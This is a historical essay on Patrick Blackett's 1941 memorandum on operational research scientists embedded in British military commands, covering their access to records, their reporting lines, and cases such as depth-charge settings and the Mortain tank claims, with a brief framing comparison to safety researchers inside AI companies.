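# Blackett's terms for scientists advising military commands, and what they offer safety researchers in AI companies

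## What did Blackett propose in 1941?

Operational research is the scientific study of operations already under way, meant to help those in charge run them better. It developed in Britain around the start of the Second World War, when civilian scientists moved into the headquarters of the Royal Air Force (RAF), the army and the navy and began to measure what weapons and tactics achieved in action. The physicist Patrick Blackett (1897–1974) led three groups of these scientists in turn. In the autumn of 1941 he wrote a memorandum of a few pages, "Scientists at the Operational Level", which set out what such scientists were for, which material they should work on and where in a headquarters they belonged.

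Blackett had in mind embedded analysts, researchers who work inside the organisation whose operations they study. They saw its secrets and failures, and they needed the goodwill of the officers whose results they measured. Safety researchers at AI companies are in a similar position because they look for dangers in models that their employers build and sell, so the wartime terms are relevant to them too.

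### Commands, operations rooms and laboratories

A command was a major British formation with one task and one headquarters. Fighter Command defended the country against air attack, Bomber Command attacked Germany, and Coastal Command protected shipping and hunted submarines. All three belonged to the RAF, which divided its commands into groups, stations and squadrons. Anti-Aircraft Command, which manned the guns, belonged to the army. A commander-in-chief headed each command and made its decisions.

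Work at headquarters centred on the operations room, where reports came in and officers directed the forces. Over the weeks, its papers built up into a record of how that command had fought the war, including signals, charts of aircraft and ship movements, combat reports and weather notes.

Scientists already worked for the armed services, but mostly in technical establishments, government laboratories that were outside the commands and designed and tested weapons and equipment. Blackett had served in the navy in the First World War and then made his name in physics at Cambridge, and in 1939 he joined one of these laboratories, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, to design bombsights, according to *Patrick M. S. Blackett*, a biography from INFORMS, the American professional society for operations research.

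Radar made the distance between laboratory and headquarters a practical problem, because somebody had to turn uncertain readings of approaching aircraft into orders for pilots. "Operational research" first meant fitting radar into RAF tactics. By 1941, according to INFORMS's *The Origins of OR*, the term covered any research that helped officers develop tactics and plan operations, whether or not it involved new technology. Much of the work was gathering data and doing basic statistics. In a despatch printed in The Gazette, the British state's official journal, a wartime head of Fighter Command wrote that the scientists at his headquarters had improved the handling and filtering of radar information. He added that their way of working had begun with Fighter Command's problems and then spread to every other RAF command.

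Anti-aircraft gunners faced the same difficulty in the autumn of 1940, when German bombers came over London mostly in the dark and the gunners could not see their targets. The army was then delivering gun-laying radar sets, which were meant to supply the target's position, to the batteries around the city. Much of this equipment "had hardly passed the laboratory stage" (Alton and Latham-Jackson, 1980, *Catalogue of the papers of Ivor Evans*). The radar reading had to go to a predictor, a mechanical calculator that helped the crew aim ahead of a moving aircraft, and from there to the gun. A successful bench test of the radar set did not show how the whole chain would work when soldiers operated it on a gun site at night.

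### Three posts in sixteen months

General Frederick Pile, commander-in-chief of Anti-Aircraft Command, took Blackett on as his scientific adviser after discussions with the physiologist A. V. Hill. Alton and Latham-Jackson and INFORMS date the appointment to August 1940, while *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* (Copp, 1994) dates it to September. Blackett's surviving papers include an exchange with Hill about the date, so even the people involved may have been unsure of it.

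Blackett's choice of staff foreshadowed the memorandum. He wanted people with a good scientific training but no specialist knowledge of radio, and he set them to study radar sets, predictors and guns in use. Alton and Latham-Jackson name eight original members. One of them, Ivor Evans, had taken his physics degree only the year before Blackett picked him at an interview in October 1940. The earliest members had already started when a meeting on 8 October settled how the group would work. Outsiders called the group "Blackett's Circus". By 10 November Blackett had written a three-page note on the chance of hitting an aircraft with radar-controlled fire. It was one of a series of reports on "rounds per bird", or shells fired for each aircraft brought down. He amended some of the note's figures six weeks later.

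In March 1941 he moved to Coastal Command and built a second group to study the war against German submarines, or U-boats. The gunnery group continued without him and that summer became the basis of the Army Operational Research Group. Coastal Command's patrol planes were black, and Blackett suspected that this made them easy for a submarine's lookouts to spot against the usual overcast of the North Atlantic. A few quick experiments confirmed this, and the command repainted its planes white. HistoryNet reports the group's own estimate that the share of surfaced U-boats escaping detection by an approaching patrol fell from more than two-thirds to as little as 10 percent. The lower figure was a calculation for the best conditions, not a count over all patrols. The case shows what he meant by working at the operational level, since the question concerned tactics as much as equipment.

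His third post was Chief Adviser on Operational Research at the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the navy. The sources disagree about when it began. His transfer is dated 10 December 1941 in Alton, Weiskittel and Latham-Jackson's *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Patrick Maynard Stuart Blackett* and in *Scientists at the Operational Level*, the Royal Society's catalogue entry for the memorandum. Another entry in the Royal Society's catalogue, *Papers on Convoy Size and Anti U-Boat Campaign*, has him attached to the Admiralty from January 1942. The first date may be his formal appointment and the second the start of regular work, though no source explains the difference. He stayed for the rest of the war, from 1944 as Director of Naval Operational Research.

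Blackett said that the title "virtual founder" of operational research, which admirers later gave him, was not literally true, and the Fighter Command despatch supports him. By the time he wrote his memorandum, he could generalise from groups already at work, including two of his own. The RAF was also starting to turn its scattered groups into a regular system of operational research sections, each a group of scientists attached to a command's headquarters.

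### A talk to the Admiralty, and its several texts

The memorandum began as a talk that Blackett gave to senior Admiralty staff on 16 September 1941, while he was still at Coastal Command. In it he explained what an operational research section did. The copy of the memorandum in his papers is headed "Notes on Statement to Admiralty Panel on 16.9.41". Blackett won the Admiralty post through the talk and the memorandum together.

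Two other dates have been given for the paper. Blackett dated it December 1941 when he published it in 1962, and his biographer Bernard Lovell corrected this to 31 October. The archivists of the Contemporary Scientific Archives Centre (2024) rejected both and chose 16 September, based on the heading. They are surely right about the talk, but Blackett may have written the notes afterwards, as people often do, and Lovell's October date could belong to a written version. The date affects how one reads the paper, because in September or October Blackett was making a case to a body that did not yet employ him, whereas by mid-December he would have been writing working rules for a job he already held. The earlier dates fit the tone better, since Blackett spends much of the text arguing that such sections are worth having at all.

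The memorandum exists in more than one version. Besides the notes themselves, the Contemporary Scientific Archives Centre lists a heavily revised copy among Blackett's drafts for his 1948 article "Operational Research". That article reproduced the memorandum alongside a 1943 methodological paper, and Blackett (1962) reprinted it in his essay collection *Studies of War*. The RAF's official history of its operational research sections, *Operational Research in the R.A.F*, includes the text as its first appendix and describes it as a note that Blackett prepared in 1941.

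It is hard to tell how much the revisions changed the memorandum's meaning. Its best-known sentence, on running a war "by gusts of emotion", is worded the same in the archivists' quotation from the wartime notes and in the RAF appendix, which is mildly reassuring. Other words may differ from those the Admiralty panel heard, so it would be rash to rely heavily on any one of them.

### The memorandum, part by part

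Blackett opened his five-part paper by saying that scientists should be in close touch with operations so that operational staffs could get scientific advice on matters that the technical establishments did not handle. He wrote that the staffs supply the data and "the operational outlook", and that the scientists analyse the data using scientific methods and can then give useful advice.

Blackett then argued that scientists had to do this analysis in or near an operations room. The material they needed was there, and the services could not generally release it to the technical establishments because it was secret. This argument is neater than a general plea for closeness between scientists and officers, because it depends only on who may see which papers. He also allowed for sections lower down, at commands, groups, stations or squadrons, as circumstances required. These are air force units,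 though his audience was naval, and the text plainly grew out of his months at Coastal Command.

Blackett began the second and longest part by explaining why operations should be studied more scientifically when the services already had specialist officers studying them. Many operations involve probability and the theory of errors, he wrote, which scientists learn and serving officers in general do not. He added that the ablest officers necessarily hold important executive posts and so have no time for detailed analysis. He also claimed that experience in many parts of the war effort had shown such analysis to be of the utmost value and its absence to be sometimes disastrous. He named no cases, so an Admiralty reader would have had to accept this claim on trust or on Blackett's reputation.

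He then described a typical piece of work:

1. Take the records of some operation, for instance air attacks on U-boats over the previous six months.
2. Analyse them as quantitatively as possible.
3. "Explain" the results in the scientific sense, by which he meant bringing them into numerical relation with the other operational facts and with the known performance of the weapons.
4. Consider whether a change of tactics would improve the results.

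Blackett considered collecting data very important in itself, because operational staffs often did not know what their forces were actually achieving. He wanted the sections to study the accumulated record and leave "hot news" alone unless someone specifically asked for help with it. He also warned that small numbers mislead, giving the example of two weapons whose few recorded successes seem to contradict the laboratory's figures.

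Blackett made fairly modest claims for what numbers could do. He wrote that the scientist very often ends up agreeing with the common-sense view, but that a numerical proof gives people more confidence in the tactics they are using. In his example, two officers disagree about whether A or B is best. Analysis may show that A is better by some percentage in January and worse by another in June, so each officer was right about part of the year. He made his remark about gusts of emotion after this example.

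The same part covers operational experiments. The services put new devices into use with little testing in wartime, so Blackett proposed treating the first months of service as an extension of the development trials. The section would act as liaison between the operational staff, the department that had produced the device and the unit that had tested it. Blackett also suggested that the scientists and the controllers, the officers who directed operations, could sometimes arrange operations to yield data on a doubtful point. To compare patterns of anti-submarine sweep by aircraft, for example, calculations would come first, then tests in real operations, perhaps over a long period. This would give the scientists some influence on what the forces did from day to day, which they would exercise in collaboration with the controllers.

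In the third part, on reports, Blackett proposed that sections write periodic reports on various aspects of operations, and that these circulate widely except where secrecy prevented it. In the air force, he wanted them to reach the squadrons so that aircrews would read them and understand tactics better.

In part four, Blackett discussed how commands requested new weapons. A command's request went through a ministry department, which he described as partly a filter room, partly a specialised department and partly a post office, before reaching a technical establishment. Only people at the command and its groups and stations knew the real operational facts. Unless officers and scientists there worked out the request together, it might match neither the real need nor what was technically possible, and he thought this had already wasted considerable effort. A section could explain operational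 facts to the laboratories and technical possibilities to the officers. But Blackett thought laboratories should also keep dealing directly with operational units, and he called that contact generally essential.

In the fifth part, on organisation and staff, Blackett proposed that a section be an integral part of its command and work as closely as possible with the command's other departments, with its head answering directly to the commander-in-chief.

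### Which terms are Blackett's, and from when

When Blackett set out these scientists' work in 1941, he did not lay down the best-known rule about them, which is that they advised and did not decide. He wrote of "advice", and in his remark about able officers in executive posts he assumed that officers would keep running operations, but he neither barred the scientists from decisions nor argued that they should stay out of them. The explicit statements of the rule are by others or came later. The air force commander Sir John Slessor, quoted in the RAF history, wrote that no experienced operational research scientist would claim to replace the commander. Blackett returned to the method and scope of the work in papers of 1943 and 1950.

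Readers tend to credit Blackett with other terms that come from Harold Larnder, a scientist who wrote a paper in June 1943 on the reports of Coastal Command's section. The label "doctrine" also came later. Blackett gave the Admiralty a talk with notes, and several people contributed the terms under which the wartime sections worked.

| Term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Analysts use the raw records of operations and work in or near the operations room | 1941 memorandum, part 1 |
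| Analysts give advice | 1941 memorandum, part 1 |
| They study past operations, and current news only on request | 1941 memorandum, part 2 |
| They may arrange operations with the controllers to settle a doubtful point | 1941 memorandum, part 2 |
| Their reports circulate widely, as far as secrecy allows | 1941 memorandum, part 3 |
| They help the command to frame its requests for new weapons | 1941 memorandum, part 4 |
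| The section belongs to the command, and its head answers directly to the commander-in-chief | 1941 memorandum, part 5; Larnder wrote in 1943 that sections were "solely responsible" to him |
| The commander-in-chief settles the scope of the section's work | Larnder, 1943 |
| The section may report on a subject that nobody has asked about | Larnder, 1943 |
| Analysts do not take decisions | Wartime practice and later writing, including Slessor's |

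## What records could the analysts see, and why did it matter?

Scientists at a command's headquarters could read the records of its operations and talk to the crews who had flown them. They could also attend the meetings where officers decided what to do next, if the officers thought to invite them. A few learned what British code-breakers were reading in German signals. Blackett's memorandum put the records first among these kinds of access. Each kind required separate permission, so a section could have one without the others.

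### Why the scientists had to go to the papers

Blackett wanted the analysis done near the operations room because secrecy kept the technical establishments from seeing the papers held there. The people who knew most about a radar set or a bomb therefore could not study how it performed in the war.

He had worked from such material himself a few months earlier. On a visit to the navy's command centre in Liverpool in April 1941, he saw a wall chart of the known U-boat positions west of Britain. According to HistoryNet, he used the hours that Coastal Command's aircraft were flying and the time that U-boats spent on the surface to work out, on the back of an envelope, that the crews should have been sighting four times as many U-boats as they were. The search for an explanation led to the white paint.

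His section at Coastal Command then went through every sighting up to May 1941. The results are in *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), the Air Ministry's official history, which reprints his memorandum. In nearly 40 percent of the sightings the U-boat was already diving when the crew first saw it, and in another 20 percent only the periscope was showing. So at least 60 percent of these U-boats had seen the aircraft first. The true figure was higher, because the records didn't include U-boats that dived before anyone saw them.

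Even analysts who worked inside a headquarters could not get every record. H2S, a radar carried by bombers, gave the crew a rough picture of the ground below, and in the spring of 1943 crews using it failed to recognise even Hamburg and Wilhelmshaven. One remedy was to photograph the radar screen over German towns and learn what each town looked like. Security rules forbade such photographs until the end of 1943.

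### Rebuilding a raid from its paperwork

Bomber Command's section had access to all the information on the command's past operations. It needed much of this information because nobody at headquarters had seen the raids, and the crews, who flew at night, often did not know where they had been. After three raids on the port of Stettin in September 1941, crews handed in photographs they believed they had taken over the city. Interpreters found that most had been taken more than four miles from the city centre, and several at two or three times that distance.

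The first of the analysts' three main sources was the sortie raid report. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. When a crew landed, an intelligence officer at the squadron asked them which target they had attacked and how they had identified it, and wrote down their answers. He recorded the time of the attack to the nearest minute and the height to the nearest thousand feet, along with the heading, the airspeed and what the bomb aimer had in his sight. He also asked about damage, faulty equipment and departures from the ordered route. The Air Ministry's history prints an example from a Halifax bomber that attacked Munich on the night of 2 October 1943. The crew bombed at 21:31 from 18,000 feet, aiming at green marker flares, one of which they had seen burst two minutes earlier. They also reported Lancasters passing 200 feet below them.

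The idea for the form came from a conference of group commanders on 9 August 1941, some weeks before the section formally existed. No. 5 Group, which already used something similar, tried it out that November and December, and all the operational groups adopted it from 1 April 1942. The questions changed as headquarters branches needed different information, and the analysts had a particular say in them. They used the number of operations a captain had completed as evidence of his experience, and the time at which a marker burst to help pick out German decoy markers. Each question took up the time of an exhausted crew and a busy intelligence officer, so headquarters removed questions as soon as it no longer needed the answers.

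Existing records lacked some of the information the analysts wanted. For example, they could not tell from navigators' logs how often crews took bearings from the stars, so they devised a special report form and learned that about 40 percent of crews did so.

The second source was photographs. Bombers carried cameras that recorded the scene at the moment of bombing, and if the ground was visible, interpreters could fix the aircraft's position quite accurately. Over a burning city, the film often showed only streaks of light, because the camera was fixed to the aircraft and its shutter stayed open, so each fire traced the aircraft's movements on the film. Interpreters learned to match these fire patterns to a mosaic of the whole target, and could then place aircraft whose films they would previously have thrown away. In some raids they plotted as many as 500 aircraft this way.

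The third source was evidence of the damage. Reconnaissance aircraft photographed the target by day, and specialists outside Bomber Command wrote reports on what the pictures showed.

The analysts used the sortie reports to draw a chart so large that they called it the "Table-cloth". Each column stood for one minute of the raid, and each half-inch square stood for one aircraft. A coloured symbol in the square showed what the crew had aimed at, and a second symbol showed if interpreters had plotted the aircraft's photograph. The markers were drawn above the squares, so a green marker that burned for seven minutes became a green line across seven columns. Readers could see which markers were alight when each crew bombed and follow an attack as it drifted away from the target.

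Once the analysts had reduced each raid to numbers, they could compare series of raids. They found that a higher proportion of aircraft was lost in raids lasting more than 35 minutes, and that the aircraft at the back of the stream were in the most danger. They used such results to argue for shorter and denser raids.

The analysts had no forms from crews whose aircraft did not come back, which was a serious gap in a study of losses. To estimate how many bombers collided over Germany, they had to combine the number that returned with collision damage, a theoretical collision rate and a guess at the chance of surviving a collision. In their reports, they cautiously put the loss from collisions at no more than 0.2 percent of sorties. They got a better check in the autumn and winter of 1944, after the Allied armies had reached the German frontier. Of the aircraft that collided over enemy territory,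 64 percent went missing, which agreed well with the earlier estimates.

### How deep should a depth charge explode?

Up to August 1941, Coastal Command's aircraft did little harm to U-boats with depth charges, which are bombs that explode underwater, usually at a depth set beforehand. About 1 percent of their attacks definitely sank a U-boat, another 2.5 percent probably sank one, and 15 percent caused some damage. The physicist E. J. Williams, who worked in Blackett's section, studied these attacks to find out why so few had succeeded.

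The charges were set to explode at 100 to 150 feet. In *Blackett's War*, a review of Budiansky's book of the same title, the naval analyst Brian McCue explains that this setting was an estimate of how deep a U-boat could get in the 50 seconds that passed, on average, between its disappearance and the aircraft's arrival overhead. The estimate was reasonable, but in 50 seconds a U-boat could also move sideways in a direction the aircraft's crew had no way of knowing, so they could not locate it.

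Williams looked at the individual attacks behind the average. In about 40 percent of them, the U-boat was still visible when the aircraft attacked or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. The crew then knew where to aim, and he estimated that such a U-boat was about ten times as important a target as one that had been submerged for longer. Experiments suggested that the standard 250-pound charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet. A charge that exploded at 100 feet therefore could not sink a U-boat shallower than about 80 feet, so it was harmless to the U-boats that crews had the best chance of hitting. Williams recommended a much shallower setting and a tighter pattern of charges.

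Laboratories had measured the lethal radius of a depth charge, but only the attack reports could show how long each U-boat had been out of sight when the charges fell. A scientist who had only the average time would have had no reason to question the depth setting.

Before Williams, a paper of December 1939 had pointed out that surfaced U-boats mattered. Coastal Command's air staff accepted the point, yet the settings stayed too deep to do much damage. Williams added a count, which made the size of the mistake hard to ignore. Even so, Timothy Walton, an independent scholar who has studied Coastal Command's analysts, describes a long, gradual process of winning over the air staff. The equipment was also slow to arrive. According to the Air Ministry's history, a firing device that worked at 25 feet was not available until July 1942.

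The section also pressed for a stronger explosive, because the volume in which a charge is lethal grows with the cube of the lethal radius. A 20 percent larger radius gives 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73 times the volume. Charges filled with Torpex, a stronger explosive, arrived in April 1942.

The chance that an attack on a visible U-boat would sink it rose from 2 or 3 percent in 1941 to about 40 percent in 1944. McCue credits Williams's advice with a major increase in successful attacks, which seems right, but the advice can't account for the whole rise. The explosive had also improved and, as Walton notes, the training of U-boat crews had got worse.

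### Four successes against two

In the memorandum's example, a laboratory calculates that weapon A is 50 percent more efficient than weapon B, but in action over some period, A scores two successes and B scores four. The question is then whether B is really the better weapon.

To answer this, he pointed to the Poisson distribution, which describes random events that happen at a steady average rate. He gave the formula but did not do the calculation. If the average number of hits in a given time is m, the chance of exactly x hits is e^(−m) × m^x ÷ x!, where x! means x × (x − 1) × … × 1.

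The calculation is easier if we take the six successes as given and ask how they would divide between the weapons. Suppose the forces used both weapons equally often. If the weapons are equally good, each success has a 0.5 chance of being B's. If A is 50 percent better, A gets 1.5 successes on average for every one of B's, so the chance is 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4. There are 15 ways to choose which four of the six successes are B's, six ways to choose five, and one way to choose all six.

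| B's successes out of six | If the weapons are equal | If A is 50 percent better |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 × 0.5⁶ = 0.234 | 15 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6² = 0.138 |
| 5 | 6 × 0.5⁶ = 0.094 | 6 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6 = 0.037 |
| 6 | 0.5⁶ = 0.016 | 0.4⁶ = 0.004 |
| 4 or more | 0.344 | 0.179 |

Weapon B would do at least this well 34 percent of the time if the two weapons were equally effective, and 18 percent of the time if the laboratory was right. A commander who stopped using weapon A on this evidence could easily be making a mistake.

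The result is still some evidence that B is better. If B is 50 percent better than A, a score of exactly four to two is 2.25 times as likely as it would be if A were 50 percent better than B. An officer who previously thought the laboratory's figure nine times as likely as its reverse should now think it four times as likely.

A longer record would settle the matter. If A were really 50 percent better, B would have less than a 1 percent chance of leading by sixteen successes to eight or better, the same proportion as before. This was a practical reason to let analysts see a whole command's reports over many months, since one squadron would rarely have enough successes to judge by.

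The analysts also needed the reports of attacks that failed. The table assumes that crews used both weapons equally often, but the successes alone don't show how often they tried each one. If crews had used B twice as often as A, B would account for four or more of the six successes 49 percent of the time even if A were 50 percent better, which would largely explain the puzzle.

### Visits to the crews

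Reports only covered what somebody had thought to ask about, so the analysts also went to the air stations. One Coastal Command scientist worked on how crews looked out for U-boats. He lectured them on scanning the sea regularly, studied how they used binoculars, and invented a support to take the weight off their arms on long watches. Bomber Command attached scientists to its groups as "scientific observers", who helped with day-to-day problems and got data to the main section more quickly. Analysts occasionally flew on operations.

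The analysts were not always welcome. T. E. Easterfield, studying aircraft maintenance for Coastal Command, recalled a base commander who greeted him by asking what on earth another scientist could find to do there. HistoryNet reports that the study produced a simple formula for planning maintenance, that the formula doubled the hours each aircraft could fly in a month, and that the whole command soon adopted it.

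Dress affected who would talk to the analysts. The Admiralty gave James Hamilton, a physicist who joined Blackett's group there in 1943, the rank of lieutenant and a uniform for active service and meetings with senior staff, according to *Operational Research*, a chapter of an online biography of him. The head of the RAF's section in the Mediterranean disliked uniforms because he thought they made it harder to approach the lower ranks as equals. Both could be right, since a uniform that helped analysts deal with senior officers might well make lower ranks less willing to talk to them.

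### Who knew about the decrypted signals?

The most closely guarded information in any headquarters was Ultra, the intelligence that British code-breakers at Bletchley Park obtained by reading German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. According to a lecture published by King's College London (1992), Ultra began contributing to the war in the spring of 1941. The code-breakers broke the naval version of Enigma that June.

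Winston Churchill, the prime minister, let few people read Enigma decrypts. The International Churchill Society (2013) quotes his order adding the heads of Fighter Command and Bomber Command to the list, on condition that they told nobody who worked under them and opened the boxes themselves. The list soon had thirty-one people. As long as that order held, neither commander could show decrypts to his own scientists. Bomber Command's analysts did receive details of intercepted German wireless traffic for their work on losses, but plenty of the traffic sent by crews and ground stations had nothing to do with Enigma, so this doesn't show that the analysts knew Enigma had been broken.

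Decrypts were shared more widely in the war at sea. The Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre analysed the naval decrypts and dealt directly with the officers who ran operations at Coastal Command, according to a history published by the US Department of Defense. Blackett is the clearest case of a scientist who was given access to this intelligence. He had overall responsibility for the contact between operational research and signals intelligence in the Battle of the Atlantic, and he signed at least one resulting report. His access probably began when he moved to the Admiralty around the turn of 1942, though he may have learned something earlier at Coastal Command. It is less clear how many of his staff knew. The timing was unlucky, because the German navy began using an Enigma machine with a fourth wheel in February 1942, and the code-breakers could not read its messages until December.

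This gap matters for one case that looks like a joint success. During 1941 Coastal Command's crews began to lose radar contacts for no obvious reason. Walton writes that by the autumn of 1942 the analysts had combined operational data with intelligence and deduced that U-boats were carrying receivers that picked up the aircraft's radar. But the U-boats' messages had been unreadable for most of 1942, so the intelligence may well have come from a source other than decrypts.

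Knowing about Ultra would also help analysts avoid crediting the wrong thing for a success. If an aircraft was sent to a patch of sea because of a decrypt and the crew found a U-boat there, an analyst unaware of the decrypt would credit the radar or the search pattern. The US Navy's antisubmarine analysts had to devise measures of how well each part of an operation worked, including the detection of the enemy. A later American study, *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* of the Battle of the Atlantic, grew out of that work and tried to assess what code-breaking had contributed on both sides.

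### Garston and the 600-pound bomb

In 1943 Fighter Command's section moved from the headquarters at Stanmore to Garston, a few miles away. The Air Ministry's history says that the section's work soon fell below standard because it was separated from the operations and intelligence branches. The section later returned to headquarters, which by then belonged to Air Defence of Great Britain, Fighter Command's successor.

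Blackett's argument about secrecy doesn't quite explain this. The scientists were still part of the command and presumably still had permission to read its papers. But they had lost daily contact with the officers, who could tell them what a report had left out or which question had become urgent that week. The move may not have been the only cause. The same history says the section had taken on so much routine statistical work that its staff had swollen and its research had suffered, and that its ties to the operational side were looser than those at Coastal Command. The history gives no figures for the decline.

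Analysts could lose access to meetings just as easily. At Bomber Command they sat on the committees that dealt with radio counter-measures, where they reported how existing measures were working and set out the facts before a decision. In Coastal Command's early days, however, the air staff held some meetings without the scientists. At one of these it decided to replace the 250-pound depth charge with a 600-pound bomb. The official history calls this decision almost certainly a mistake. It says a 100-pound bomb would have been better if the command had needed a replacement, but that neither bomb was desirable in practice because the depth charge remained the best weapon of its type throughout the war.

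That history relies mainly on postwar accounts of the individual sections, so this judgment may come from the people who were excluded from the meeting. They did have relevant evidence, though, because the section had already studied the attack records and the experiments on lethal radius. Nobody was at the meeting to present that work.

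## Whom did the analysts report to?

The rule that a section's head answered directly to the commander-in-chief kept the analysts apart from the people who made the equipment, most of whom worked for two ministries. The Ministry of Aircraft Production, created in May 1940, developed and produced equipment for the RAF, and the Ministry of Supply did much the same for the army. Officials who had spent two years on a new bombsight would want to hear that it worked, and a scientist hoping for promotion in their ministry would know this. A commander had more reason to want an accurate answer, because he stood to lose aircrews if the bombsight didn't work.

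The danger was practical, because the RAF's first analysts came from the organisations that developed or supplied its equipment. Larnder's group at Fighter Command, formed in September 1939, consisted of staff from Bawdsey Research Station, where scientists had been developing radar. At Bomber Command, A. E. Woodward-Nutt of the Ministry of Aircraft Production began to study losses in June 1940, and his colleague Basil Dickins continued the work. Coastal Command borrowed J. C. Kendrew from the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), the main radar laboratory, in the autumn of 1940. He was supposed to study the performance of a new radar for finding ships, but his main task was to visit the squadrons receiving it and teach them about it. The Air Ministry's history does not count this as proper operational research.

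Later the sections resisted a tendency to become what the history calls a "sales agency" for TRE's devices. Their occasional disputes with the laboratory usually led to better equipment.

### Two lines to a commander

At Coastal Command, Blackett was the commander-in-chief's personal adviser for three months before the section existed. Larnder came from Fighter Command to advise on setting it up. The section never had more than about 25 members, and it kept close ties to the operational branches of its headquarters. By mid-1943 Larnder was running it. He had so many junior scientists to direct that he risked neglecting the commander-in-chief's most urgent questions, so he appointed a deputy to take over some of the supervision.

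Such closeness could also bias the analysts. Larnder wrote that a section's "absolute and paramount duty" was to serve the interests of its command, and commands competed for aircraft. Coastal Command wanted to keep attacking U-boats as they crossed the Bay of Biscay, while powerful opponents elsewhere thought these patrols took aircraft away from the bombing of Germany. Coastal Command's section had to assess what the patrols achieved while its own headquarters was defending them.

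Its method offered some protection against wishful thinking. In two reports in 1942, Williams related the number of sightings to four other quantities:

sightings = density of surfaced U-boats × aircraft speed × hours flown × search width

Multiplying the last three gives the area the aircraft searched. The search width is the width of the strip in which a lookout who missed nothing would have made the same number of sightings. Suppose aircraft flew 1,000 hours at 120 miles an hour with a search width of 5 miles. They would search 600,000 square miles, and with one surfaced U-boat in every 20,000 square miles they should make 30 sightings. If they made only 15, either the crews were missing U-boats or the estimate of density was wrong. The speed, hours and sightings came from Coastal Command's own records, but the density depended heavily on the Admiralty's estimates of U-boat traffic. Someone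 outside the command could therefore check an important part of the calculation.

At Bomber Command the reporting line was longer. Sir Richard Peirse, then commander-in-chief, asked for a section in August 1941, and it started on 18 September under Dickins. It reported to the Senior Air Staff Officer, and later to the Deputy Commander-in-Chief, once that post existed. The IBCC Digital Archive's *Officers advanced school*, an RAF training paper, describes the Senior Air Staff Officer as the commander's right-hand man, who usually coordinated some or all of the staff's work for him.

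This made practical sense, because by 1944 the section had 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants, and a commander-in-chief could hardly direct so many people day by day. Dickins kept the right to see him at any time, so the Senior Air Staff Officer could not formally block a finding. But this right was useful only if Dickins was willing to use it. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked in the section, said in an interview for Web of Stories that Dickins never told Sir Arthur Harris, commander-in-chief from February 1942, anything Harris did not want to hear.

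### The army's analysts under the Ministry of Supply

The army began with the arrangement that the RAF's rule was meant to prevent. In May 1941 Blackett's old gunnery group and a radio school became the Operational Research Group of the Air Defence Research and Development Establishment, a laboratory under the Ministry of Supply. Copp writes that this left the group with very little direct connection to the army. The physicist Sir Charles Darwin became scientific adviser to the Army Council, with permission to suggest methods of waging war "from the scientific standpoint", but the heads of the army's branches also sat on the council and strongly opposed any interference in operations.

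In August 1942 a member of parliament asked the Minister of Supply which officer was responsible for the army's sections. The minister replied that seven sections were at work, and that Darwin's office, on the army's side, and a controller in the Ministry of Supply were jointly responsible for them (Hansard, 1942). The joint control lasted until February 1943, when the group left the laboratory and became the Army Operational Research Group, with eight sections covering subjects from infantry operations to land mines.

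Analysts attached to an army headquarters could not always do useful work either. The section sent to the Middle East in 1942 belonged to the general headquarters in Cairo. It proposed to study how well anti-tank guns performed, but learned that this was only possible in the battle area, where no officer from Cairo except the commander-in-chief could go. In Italy, another section wrote fifteen reports, twelve of them about artillery fire, but had no way to get local commanders to act on them. One of its researchers blamed the lack of a powerful sponsor.

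Charles Ellis, who succeeded Darwin, tried to provide one for the invasion of France. Late in 1943 he asked General Bernard Montgomery, the new commander of 21 Army Group, whether he would like a small team of scientists to observe his battles. Montgomery reportedly answered, "I observe my own battles." He did accept a scientific adviser on his staff and a larger research section, but he refused a formal link with the research group in England because he would not let outsiders see operational information.

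The adviser was Basil Schonland, a South African physicist with military experience. He became a brigadier, which in theory made him the equal of the heads of intelligence and operations, and he had ready access to Montgomery's chief of staff, Freddie de Guingand. In July 1944 two analysts studied the bombing of Caen on their own initiative and found that it had done little to help the ground attack. Schonland took their report to de Guingand. The section was then ordered to study every later heavy bomber operation in support of the army, so the army would have its own assessment of what the air force had achieved.

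The value of a separate assessment became clear at Mortain that August. The RAF claimed that its rocket-firing Typhoons had destroyed 89 German tanks. The army's analysts searched the ground and found only 43 tanks, of which rockets had hit 7 and American ground forces had destroyed 19. The Germans could have towed some damaged tanks away, and the analysts agreed that air attack might have frightened crews into abandoning others, but neither possibility comes close to justifying the RAF's figure.

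The air force had its own analysts at Mortain, and its headquarters accepted the facts in the army's report but objected to anyone using them to recommend changes in weapons or tactics. Schonland then negotiated joint investigations, and the two services' analysts did not disagree about the evidence in the four reports that followed. They found that Typhoons needed 350 rockets for a 50 percent chance of hitting a small gun position. If each rocket hits independently with probability p, then (1 − p)³⁵⁰ = 0.5, so p is about 0.002, or one hit in 500 rockets.

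So the army's analysts needed to be independent of the air force, which had claimed the success, as well as of the laboratories. The same reasoning counts against the RAF's rule, because a commander-in-chief also has a stake in how successful his operations appear.

### One naval department in London

Blackett's arrangement at the Admiralty differed from Coastal Command's. The naval analysts formed a single central department in London, which occasionally sent observers to naval commands and overseas units but had no permanent sections there. The department advised on strategy and tactics, mostly about U-boats, and also worked on gunnery, mines and radar.

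This looks like a departure from his advice that a section should be part of a command, but in London Blackett was still close to some of the people who made operational decisions, because the Admiralty directed operations at sea itself. The Air Ministry generally left that to its commands. The department also had close ties to Coastal Command's section, and Williams, who had taken over that section from Blackett, later followed him to the Admiralty.

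Unlike the RAF's analysts, the navy's had a common head. This arrangement kept them at a distance from the ships and the separate naval commands, though occasional observers partly made up for the distance.

### Civilians among officers

Most RAF analysts in Britain remained civilians. Supporters of this arrangement thought it kept the analysts impartial, presumably because their careers did not depend on the officers whose operations they were measuring. But they were not fully independent, because the Ministry of Aircraft Production recruited them and they might have to criticise equipment it had made.

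Civilian status also caused trouble over rank. The head of a section in Britain was normally a Principal Scientific Officer, a grade equivalent to wing commander, which made him junior to the heads of the air staff branches he advised. Many of his scientists also ranked below the officers they dealt with, and most of them thought they should have equal rank. The head's second title, Scientific Adviser to the commander-in-chief, and his right to see the commander directly partly made up for his junior rank. Towards the end of the war, section heads rose to the grade of Superintendent, with the honorary rank of group captain.

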